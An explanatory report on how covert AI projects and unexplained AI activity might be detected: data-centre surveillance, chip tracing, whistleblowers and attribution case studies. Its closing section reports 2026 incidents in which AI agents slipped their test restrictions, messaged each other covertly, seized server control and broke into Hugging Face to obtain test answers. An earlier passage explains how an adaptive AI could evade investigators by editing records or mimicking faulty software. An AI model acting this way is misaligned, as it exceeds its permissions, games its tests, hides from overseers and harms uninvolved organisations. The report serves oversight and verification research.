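According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Analysts can count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much heat they remove, and therefore how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

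Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's first analysis of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Some Amazon buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Repeated images also show when a site starts operating. At Horinger, builders began clearing land in October 2023. By June 2025, satellite images of the first building showed the coloured smears that spinning fans leave. In March 2026, water vapour hung over that building's cooling towers but not over a newer building, which still had a crane above it. By May, the newer building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI could therefore date the start of operations to within a few months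 without entering the site. Thermal cameras on drones can provide similar evidence from closer up.

Epoch AI's tracking of data centres has expanded quickly since *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced it in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By 3 December 2026, the group estimated that the hub covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller sites or in countries that publish fewer permits, so a data centre's absence from the hub is hardly evidence of secrecy.

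Small sites are much harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what cooling equipment would be visible at sites of different sizes, using a rounded figure of one kilowatt per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a small building | Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
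| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody is hiding them. This threshold comes from a single study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government had deliberately concealed, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

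Even a visible data centre might have nothing to do with AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a model on public infrastructure records to identify data centres that specialise in AI. The model could rank sites by likelihood but could not classify them with certainty.

### Electricity records

A developer that wants 140 MW from the grid has to apply for it, and the application reveals the project's location and size long before there is anything to photograph. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, so companies have good reason to apply early, sometimes for sites they will never finish. Some generate their own power while they wait. In the United States this leaves a different record, because gas turbines and backup diesel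 generators need air-quality permits.

A state could exempt its own project from permits and keep it off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough to power 100,000 H100s.

Once a site is running, its utility can see how much power it uses. Network operators also notice large changes in demand, as they did when a group of data centres suddenly disconnected from the Virginia grid in 2024. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which can draw 500 MW. The electricity use of a secret AI project that called itself a cryptocurrency mine would therefore not look unusual.

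Suppose that 2,000 industrial sites use a steady amount of electricity, about as much as a secret AI project would, and that one of them is such a project. A test that flagged 95% of AI sites and 5% of other sites would wrongly flag about 100 sites. Each flagged site would have roughly a 1% chance of being the project, so investigators would need to visit the flagged sites or find other evidence.

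### Chip sales and customs records

The supply of advanced chips passes through very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that accelerators need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Someone with access to these companies' records could count new accelerators as they left the factory.

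Finding out where the chips went is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for most of the rest, but that about a million might remain untraced. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden project, although the untraced chips are unlikely to be in one place.

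Smuggling shows how much official records can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power and enough for six projects of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. In contrast, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, in trade records. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 chips.

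Smugglers can make the records misleading as well as incomplete. The American think tank CNAS (2025) describes Chinese sellers who work through foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. Fortune (2026) reports that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. If the charge is true, an analyst who relied on Supermicro's sales records would have put the servers in the wrong country.

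A developer can also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent estimates came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it gives only the order of magnitude with confidence, partly because nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies use remotely. Most smuggled or rented chips probably do ordinary commercial work, so untraced chips are weak evidence of a secret project, even though they would make one possible.

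### Builders, researchers and informants

At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the 100,000-chip project would cost about $5 billion to build and equip. Contractors, equipment suppliers and banks would know that somebody was building something large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking suppliers for their records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. It also warns that investigators would struggle to find sites underwater or otherwise well hidden.

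Underwater and underground sites would be exposed at different stages. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a site on the seabed could support training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only under demanding conditions. It would be hard to hide during construction, but afterwards its heat would be detectable only in very shallow or calm water. Searchers would otherwise have to listen for it with underwater microphones or watch for maintenance. An underground site would be easier to disguise during construction, for example as a mine, but might be easier to detect once it was running.

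A secret project also needs researchers, and outsiders may notice when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he correctly suspected a bomb project. The same method would be less reliable now because AI companies already keep much of their research private.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the leading models, so there are fairly few people to watch. But their early experiments may leave almost no physical trace. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to produce about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers still need larger tests, because many ideas that work in small experiments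 fail at scale.

Informants can reveal what satellites cannot, including a project's purpose. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects and suggests offering them rewards, anonymity, and asylum for their families. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical surveillance cheap but also flood the world with disinformation. But informants can also be disastrously wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied partly on a defector who had made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

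### How much a state could hide

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to estimate how well all these methods would work together. Its scenario, *Plan A*, imagines that the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

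According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median estimate in the discussion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is slightly more than Colossus 2 has now, but the scenario is set a few years ahead, when the world would have many more chips. The median estimate does not account for the chance that somebody would discover the project later.

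The group acknowledges substantial uncertainty and says its members had different intuitions about covert projects. The estimate of more than a decade seems especially uncertain. It depends on the assumption that a project with little computing power would progress slowly, but a reader asked what would stop the project from rediscovering techniques that the agreement had banned. The estimate is also for how long the project would take to succeed, not how long it would stay hidden. The 98.5% figure depends on cooperation between the two governments and access to companies' sales records, so an observer without these would find less.

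### Secrecy without a hidden building

A company might not need a hidden building. It could use data centres that everyone already knows about and keep only their purpose secret. The argument that it could carry out an intelligence explosion in this way runs roughly as follows:

1. Large projects are hard to keep secret mainly because many people have to know about them.
2. If AI systems did most of the research, a few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers.
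3. AI workers would be easier to keep quiet than people. The company could record everything they did, erase their memories and prevent them from contacting anyone outside.
4. The company would already have enough computers, which it had built openly to serve customers. It could move them to internal research without changing the outside of a single building.
5. If the explosion took only months, it could be over before outsiders noticed.

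The company might keep the project secret to prevent theft by a foreign state, avoid provoking rivals into moving faster, or stop its own government from shutting it down or taking it over. It could tell each employee about only one part of the project and use AI to look for signs that somebody was about to leak. If it no longer needed most of its researchers, it could move them to other teams or explain their dismissal as cost-cutting.

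AI workers might reveal the project, deliberately or by accident, although the third step assumes they would keep it secret. People at AI companies are not used to military secrecy, and the more important the project, the stronger their reasons to speak. AI companies also like to publicise their successes.

Leaking a secret is easier than proving it, however. If an employee wrote online that an intelligence explosion had begun, many readers would dismiss the claim as hype. People make similar claims when nothing of the kind has happened, so the post's likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Research logs, unpublished results or a large collection of internal messages would be much more convincing, because they are harder to fake and outside experts could check them. A company could also spread false leaks beforehand to make people less likely to believe a real one.

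Rewards might produce better evidence, because they give informants a strong incentive to bring proof. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and, according to Scher, has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. But it can reward them only if somebody has broken a law, and a company that used its own computers for its own research might not have broken one.

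Another objection is that foreign intelligence services would find out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Lohn (2026) told a commission of the US Congress that secrecy gives China a reason to steal models. He argued that because the public could not use Anthropic's Mythos, China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. It is therefore doubtful that a company could hide such a project from a determined state. But a spy agency that discovered the project would probably tell only its own government, so the public might learn nothing.

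Money could be a greater difficulty in keeping a project secret, because AI companies depend on investors, who want to see products and growing revenue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These companies have to explain more about how they will use outside money as they come to depend on it more.

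A company could still raise money by selling weaker models, or by describing the secret project to a few investors in private. Much of the spending would also come before the secret phase, when the company could honestly say that it was building data centres for customers. A government could also pay for the project. In *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, six forecasters and five policy experts gave a median probability of 34% that a project led by the US government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Such a project might not be secret, but a government would have more ways to hide one than a company would.

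A company might have two further reasons not to want secrecy. It might need customers to test its models and provide training data, for example if some lessons come only from watching people use a product. And if competitors release models nearly as good, hiding its best one would lose revenue for little advantage. Both reasons are weaker if internal progress becomes very fast, because the hidden models would soon be far better than anything on sale.

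Together, the objections make it unlikely that a company could hide such a project for years. Hiding it for a few months seems much more plausible, since the company would already have finished raising money and building, and foreign spies might not reveal what they knew. But a few months of secrecy would matter only if AI progress were faster than anyone has yet observed.

### Comparing computing power with public demand

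If a company moved its computers to secret research, an outsider might notice that it had far more of them than its customers needed. Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a company has a million H100-equivalents, and the company reports that it generates 20 trillion tokens a day for customers. If each H100-equivalent can produce 50 million tokens a day, serving them takes:

20 trillion ÷ 50 million = 400,000 H100-equivalents

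The other 600,000 must be doing something else or sitting idle. But outsiders rarely know how efficiently a company runs its models. Customers would need 800,000 H100-equivalents if each produced 25 million tokens a day, but only 200,000 if each produced 100 million. The share left over could be from 20% to 80%, before allowing for error in the estimate of a million.

A company could also widen the gap unnoticed by replacing its public model with a smaller one that performed about as well. Even a large gap would be weak evidence of a secret project, because companies openly use a lot of computing power to train their next models and test new ideas. A sudden increase in the gap would be stronger evidence, for example if a company rationed its customers' use just after opening a huge data centre, but the company might still be training its next public model.

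An outsider often could not begin this calculation. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a data centre, or how much of it they use, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power under agreements that are often secret. Daily patterns in electricity use might help a little, since customers ask more questions during the day than at night. But a company can fill the quiet hours with training or research, so a steady load could reflect almost any mixture of work.

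An observer would need access to the site or its records to find out what the chips were doing. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, suggests that governments could agree to make data centres produce usage logs, or to install chips that provide cryptographic evidence of their work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes such a system as possible within a few years, given serious effort, but it would require special hardware inside the data centres. Outside evaluators working inside companies could provide some of the same information. Without such access, an observer might know a data centre's location, its owner and its computing power to within a factor of about 1.4, and still be unable to tell whether its chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to develop the next model.

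## How an unexplained change is traced to its cause

A statistical test can show that a quantity has changed, but not why. Attribution means comparing the possible explanations. An explanation that fits the evidence well can still be wrong if another fits almost as well or was much more likely to begin with.

### How evidence changes the odds

Suppose several banks lose money through strange transfers. Before looking at the details, an investigator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI acting on its own is responsible. The investigator then finds evidence that is 20 times more likely if an AI did it than if something else did. As in the example of the leak, the investigator uses Bayes' rule and multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio, 20.

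The odds that AI caused the change start at 1 to 999 and rise to 20 to 999. That is a probability of 20 ÷ 1,019, or about 2%, so AI is still very unlikely to be the cause. If the investigator had started with a probability of 1 in 10, the same evidence would have raised it to 69%.

Raising a probability of 1 in 1,000 to even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 999. A single piece of evidence is rarely that strong, but several together can be. Two pieces with a ratio of 20 each would raise the probability to about 29%, and a third would raise it to about 89%. The ratios can be multiplied like this only if the pieces are independent. Three bank employees who blame AI because they read the same news story should count as one witness at most.

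Ruling out another cause often strengthens the case for AI less than people expect, because most of the probability shifts to the likeliest remaining explanation. Suppose there is a 90% probability that a software fault caused the change, a 9.9% probability that a human thief did, and a 0.1% probability that AI did. If engineers prove that the software worked correctly, the probability of AI rises to 1% and the probability of a human thief rises to 99%.

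### Patterns that separate causes

Climate scientists face a harder version of this problem because greenhouse gases, the sun and volcanoes can all affect temperature at once. To work out how much each contributed, they use a method called *fingerprinting*, which the physicist Klaus Hasselmann developed from the late 1970s. It works because each cause should produce a different pattern. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, the layer above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both.

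The scientists calculate the pattern for each cause with a climate model and then use regression to find the combination that best matches the observations:

observed change = *a* × greenhouse pattern + *b* × solar pattern + natural variation

Suppose the model predicts that greenhouse gases would warm the lower atmosphere by 1.0°C and cool the stratosphere by 1.5°C, and that the sun would warm each by 0.5°C. Thermometers show a rise of 1.1°C in the lower atmosphere and a fall of 1.4°C in the stratosphere. Ignoring natural variation, this gives two equations:

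1.1 = 1.0*a* + 0.5*b*

−1.4 = −1.5*a* + 0.5*b*

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2.5 = 2.5*a*, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2. Greenhouse gases had the full effect the model predicted, and the sun had a fifth of its predicted effect. In real studies, scientists use measurements from many places over decades, and give less weight to measurements that vary a lot naturally. They also calculate a range of uncertainty for each multiplier. If the range for *a* excludes zero, they conclude that greenhouse gases contributed to the change.

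The method fails when two causes predict nearly the same pattern. If a brighter sun also cooled the stratosphere, many combinations of *a* and *b* would fit the temperature readings equally well, and more precise thermometers would hardly help.

An observer trying to identify AI would need similar patterns for AI and its main rivals. The table suggests some.

| Rival cause | What the rival would tend to produce | What AI would tend to produce instead |
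|---|---|---|
| Human attacker | Bursts of work with breaks, and a few targets at a time | Steady work at all hours, with many different approaches at once |
| Software fault | The same failure under the same conditions, often starting with an update | A new approach whenever somebody blocks the old one |
| Economic shock | Falling output and hiring, worst in firms short of credit or customers | Less hiring for tasks that AI can do, while output holds up |

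A software fault is the easiest cause to distinguish from AI agents acting alone, because investigators can experiment. If something keeps opening a file, they can move the file. A faulty program will keep trying the old location, whereas an AI agent may search for the new one. A human attacker is the hardest to distinguish, because a person directing AI agents would leave almost the same traces as agents acting alone. Investigators would need to see the agents' instructions to tell which had happened. Economic shocks are harder to distinguish than software faults but easier than human attackers, as the disagreement over young programmers' jobs illustrates.

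These patterns are also much less reliable than those in climate science, which come from well-tested physics. Nobody has observed a transition to advanced AI or has a trusted model of one.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

Scientists used distinct patterns to explain the ozone hole, but it took them years. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977, and one of his first tasks was to check and correct its ozone readings. In October 1983 he wrote to a NASA centre about unusually low ozone at Halley Bay, a British station, asking whether satellites could confirm it and whether a recent volcanic eruption might be the cause.

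His letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* by Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked at NASA, there is no record that anyone at the centre contacted the satellite team. The team couldn't have helped him yet anyway, because it was processing its data about nine months late.

In June 1984, the team reached the data for October 1983, and its software flagged many Antarctic readings as too low to process reliably. The team first suspected the instrument, which was well past its planned lifetime of one year. RealClimate (2017) notes that a faulty sensor is almost always the first explanation for a jump in strange readings. The team soon ruled this out and looked for a measurement from the ground. The South Pole station had reported normal ozone, about twice the satellite's figure, but that report was wrong,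 probably because of an operator's mistake. The team had to wait until October 1984 for new readings, which confirmed the satellite's. The British published first, in May 1985.

NASA's team submitted a summary of its results to a conference in December 1984, five months before the British paper came out, although many textbooks say that NASA missed the hole until that paper appeared. Bhartia and McPeters, who are defending their own colleagues, say the team noticed the problem within hours of processing the data.

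Scientists already suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage ozone. But they expected a loss of about 1% a decade, which would appear first at an altitude of about 40 km. The actual loss was between about 12 and 24 km, and average October ozone near the pole fell by 28% between 1979 and 1984. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, describe three rival explanations and what each implied:

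- Chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone. Aircraft should find a lot of chlorine monoxide, a by-product of this reaction, and very little nitrogen oxide.
- Air had started to rise over Antarctica, bringing up ozone-poor air from below. Other gases from the lower atmosphere should become more common too.
- Solar activity had created nitrogen oxides, which destroyed the ozone. Nitrogen oxides should be plentiful.

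In August and September 1987, two NASA aircraft made 25 flights from southern Chile to find the cause of the ozone loss. The project involved over 200 people and cost about $15 million (Tuck, 2017, *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*). Their measurements showed that chlorine was destroying a few per cent of the ozone each day. Nitrogen oxides were scarce, and gases from the lower atmosphere stayed roughly constant while ozone fell, which ruled out the other two theories. The scientists presented their full results in May 1988, four and a half years after Shanklin's letter. Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* reported that the results left "no doubt" that CFCs were mainly responsible.

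CFCs alone could not explain why the ozone hole opened over Antarctica and only in spring. Extreme cold was also necessary, because chlorine from CFCs becomes active on clouds that form only at very low temperatures.

After governments restricted CFCs, scientists also had to trace the ozone layer's recovery to its cause. Science in the Classroom's *The Road to Recovery* lists the recovery's fingerprints in September, including more ozone overhead, a change in how ozone is distributed by height and a smaller ozone hole. In October 2015, after a volcano erupted in Chile, the hole reached a record size for that month. Anyone who looked only at that record might have concluded that the restrictions had failed.

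### Sixty data centres leave the grid

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, operators of the power grid in northern Virginia saw demand suddenly drop by about 1,500 MW. Reuters (2025) found that 60 data centres had switched to their own generators. Someone who knew only that 60 buildings had disconnected at the same time might reasonably have suspected a coordinated attack.

The *Incident Review* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, traces the event to a failed lightning arrestor on a power line. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lowered the voltage for less than a tenth of a second.

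Data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage drops, which could explain the initial loss of demand. It did not explain why most of the demand stayed off the grid for hours, since most battery systems return to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a set of slides from NERC, labels this stage of the inquiry "Something Else Happened", with four question marks.

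Investigators completed the explanation by talking to data-centre owners. Some data centres count voltage drops and, if there are three within a minute, switch to backup power until a person reconnects them to the grid. About 1,260 MW of demand had disconnected at the third drop, 16 seconds after the first, as this rule would predict. NERC published its explanation six months after the event.

A similar event happened in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of demand left the grid. Wharton (2026) gave the likely cause 15 days later in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for the grid operator PJM. The mechanism was already known, which made the event quicker to explain but had not prevented it. PJM also reported a new complication. The voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, and this caused a second group, which had been using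 about 1,100 MW, to disconnect too.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" was obvious to people in finance. The Dow Jones index of American shares dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. A popular early theory was that a trader had made a typing error, perhaps entering "billion" instead of "million".

American regulators released preliminary findings on the flash crash of 6 May 2010 after 12 days, according to Schapiro and Gensler (2010), *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*. The regulators were already looking closely at E-minis, contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. About 250 firms had traded them in the crucial hour, and FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that one of them had sold without buying between 2.32 and 2.51 pm. The final report followed on 30 September,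 according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It took almost five months even though the regulators could obtain records of the trades.

That report concluded that one firm had set off the crash by selling 75,000 contracts with an algorithm. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next would be 900, rising to 2,700 if panic pushed trading to 30,000. The rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers, when much of it came from traders trying to get rid of what they had just bought.

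The firm was only partly to blame. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, noted that bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous and that buyers were scarce. The official report was also incomplete. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whom the report had not mentioned, with placing large fake orders that contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing fake orders, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

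### The Stuxnet worm

Stuxnet, a program that spread between computers and sabotaged industrial equipment, had probably done much of its damage before it was discovered. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found evidence of the losses in reports by international inspectors. Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke in a normal year, so anyone reading the reports when they came out could reasonably have blamed bad manufacturing.

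Sergey Ulasen, who worked for a small security company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet on 17 June 2010 while looking into an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting (Zetter, 2011). Analysts soon decided that the program was a spying tool for stealing industrial designs. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) says that this first impression was hard to correct. In August, Symantec reported that Stuxnet could rewrite the instructions of industrial controllers and hide the changes from their operators, which suggested sabotage.

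Symantec's analysts could read Stuxnet's code but could not tell what equipment it controlled. An instruction that set a number could have controlled a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt. The security expert Ralph Langner named Natanz as a possible target in September, according to his own timeline (Langner, 2010). Symantec asked the public for help, and tips from a Dutch expert on industrial networks helped it work out that Stuxnet attacked motors running at between 807 and 1,210 cycles per second. Uranium enrichment is one of the few industries that use such high speeds.

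Albright and colleagues then compared the code with what officials had told them about Iran's centrifuges. After an attack, Stuxnet returned the motors to 1,064 cycles per second, the normal speed one official had given in 2008. The match is impressive because the official gave the figure two years before Stuxnet was publicly known. During some attacks, Stuxnet sent commands to raise the speed to 1,410, close to the point at which the rotor would break apart. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the kind of motor control that Stuxnet targeted, and they called Stuxnet only "a reasonable explanation" for the damage.

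An older version of Stuxnet removed most of the doubt about the target. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) showed that this version searched for labels that matched the layout of Natanz, including its groups of 164 centrifuges. Somebody had submitted a copy to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, more than two and a half years before Ulasen's discovery. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, but neither government has officially confirmed it.

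### Havana syndrome

Some investigations never reach an agreed answer. In late 2016, staff at the American embassy in Havana began reporting strange sounds or a feeling of pressure, followed by dizziness, headaches and difficulty concentrating. Officials first suspected a sonic weapon. Two biologists later found that a recording of the supposed weapon matched the call of a Caribbean cricket.

In 2020 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences judged pulsed radio waves the most plausible explanation for some cases of Havana syndrome. In 2023 most American intelligence agencies concluded that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible. In 2024 researchers at the National Institutes of Health compared patients' brain scans with those of healthy volunteers and found no significant signs of injury. But by January 2025 two of the intelligence agencies had changed their assessment,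 judging that there was a roughly even chance a foreign actor had at least developed a weapon that could cause such harm.

Investigators had little evidence. The symptoms are common and have many causes, most patients had no brain scans from before they fell ill, and nobody caught an attacker using a weapon. As news spread, more than 1,000 American officials and relatives around the world reported similar illnesses. Some may have had migraines, others stress, and a few may have been attacked. No single explanation would then fit all the cases, even if each had a simple cause.

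### What helped and what caused delays

| Case | First explanation | Time from first notice to accepted explanation | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Typing error | 5 months, with later additions | Huge volume of trading records |
| Stuxnet | Industrial spying | About 5 months for its purpose | Concealment, unfamiliar equipment |
| Virginia data centres | Batteries reacting to voltage drops | 6 months | Grid operators did not know the data centres' settings |
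| Ozone hole | Volcano or faulty instrument | 4½ years | Late processing, a wrong reading, the need for new measurements |
| Havana syndrome | Sonic weapon | None after almost ten years | Few earlier medical records, no weapon found |

The first explanation was wrong or incomplete in every case, but it was usually a sensible place to start. NASA's team, for example, was right to check its ageing instrument. The theory that Stuxnet was built for spying did more harm, because people kept repeating it after Symantec had found evidence of sabotage.

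Old records helped in all four cases that investigators explained, and people had often kept the records for another reason. British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, long before anyone worried about CFCs. Each copy of Stuxnet contained a record of the computers it had passed through, which Symantec used to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

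In each of these cases, somebody outside the investigation knew something crucial. The faulty reading from a second instrument, at the South Pole, delayed NASA's team by about four months. British readings from Halley Bay would have confirmed the satellite's figures at once, but the British had not sent them to the international archive that NASA used. Data-centre owners knew about the three-drop rule, and the Dutch expert recognised the equipment that Stuxnet attacked. An investigation into possible AI activity would probably need similar help from cloud companies, model developers and the owners of affected systems.

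Knowing the mechanism saved the most time. The first Virginia event took six months to explain, and the one in 2026 took about two weeks. The first large anomaly caused by AI is therefore likely to take much longer to explain than later ones of the same kind.

These cases probably make attribution look easier than it is. Four of the five are well known partly because somebody solved them, and forgotten, unexplained anomalies do not appear in histories like these. The cases also come from fields with unusually good records.

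### When the cause adapts

NASA's flights did not change how CFCs behaved, and NERC's inquiry did not change the data centres' safety rules. Stuxnet was harder to trace because its makers had expected someone to look. Its older version recorded normal readings from the plant and replayed them during an attack, so that operators would see nothing wrong. A second display connected to the same controller would have shown the same false readings.

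But Stuxnet could only follow instructions that its makers had written in advance. Once Symantec had a copy, the program could do nothing to mislead the analysts further. A capable AI might notice an investigation and respond to it, which would weaken most of the methods that worked in the other cases:

- Old records would be reliable only if the AI could not edit them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do.
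- A second instrument would have to be out of the AI's reach, for example a power meter with no network connection.
- Knowledge of the mechanism would go out of date if the AI changed its methods after each discovery, so later cases might take as long as the first.
- A published fingerprint would show the AI what to avoid. An agent could work only in office hours, or repeat a mistake on purpose to look like faulty software.

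An AI that learns to hide its activity can greatly change the odds. Suppose a pattern of activity appears in 80 of 100 cases caused by AI and 4 of 100 cases with other causes. Finding it has a likelihood ratio of 20, as in the example of the banks. If the AI learns to hide the pattern three times out of four, it appears in only 20 of 100 AI cases, and the ratio falls to 5. If the probability of AI was 1 in 1,000 beforehand, finding the pattern would then raise it to only 0.5%.

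Not finding the pattern also becomes less informative. Before the AI adapted, the pattern was missing from 20 of 100 AI cases and 96 of 100 others, so its absence reduced the odds of AI over other causes by a factor of about five. After the AI adapted, the pattern was missing from 80 of 100 AI cases, so its absence hardly changed the odds. The AI and a human criminal could also each leave false clues that point to the other.

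The best evidence would be material collected before the AI had any reason to hide. A comparable case is the copy of Stuxnet that a scanning service held from 2007. Investigators could also pick systems at random to inspect and keep some of their tests secret. But secrecy would make the results harder to check, so outsiders would have to take the conclusions partly on trust.

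## How the AI agents acting outside their tests in 2026 were noticed

In 2026, during training and testing, AI agents from OpenAI and other developers got around their restrictions and reached systems they were not supposed to use, usually to find answers to their tasks. The developers had not intended this and often learned of it months later, although the agents left a lot of evidence on public websites and company servers and mostly did not try to hide it. The incidents therefore show how quickly people notice unexplained AI activity and what they think it is.

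### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. They were taking a hacking test and suspected that Hugging Face held the answers. OpenAI's technical report describes three earlier occasions on which the company's own staff saw related behaviour:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a company server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
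- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and saw that agents were exchanging messages on the server. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Hacking tests resumed two days later.

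The responders in June identified the cause correctly but did not think it serious enough to act on. One reason may be that a network scan did not seem strange in a hacking test, which is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The messages should have been more worrying, since nobody had given these agents a way to talk to each other. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the message board or its significance.

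Hugging Face noticed the intrusion independently. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intruder carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company concluded that AI agents were responsible but could not tell which model they used. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

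OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off another security alert at the company. Responders first connected this attack to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

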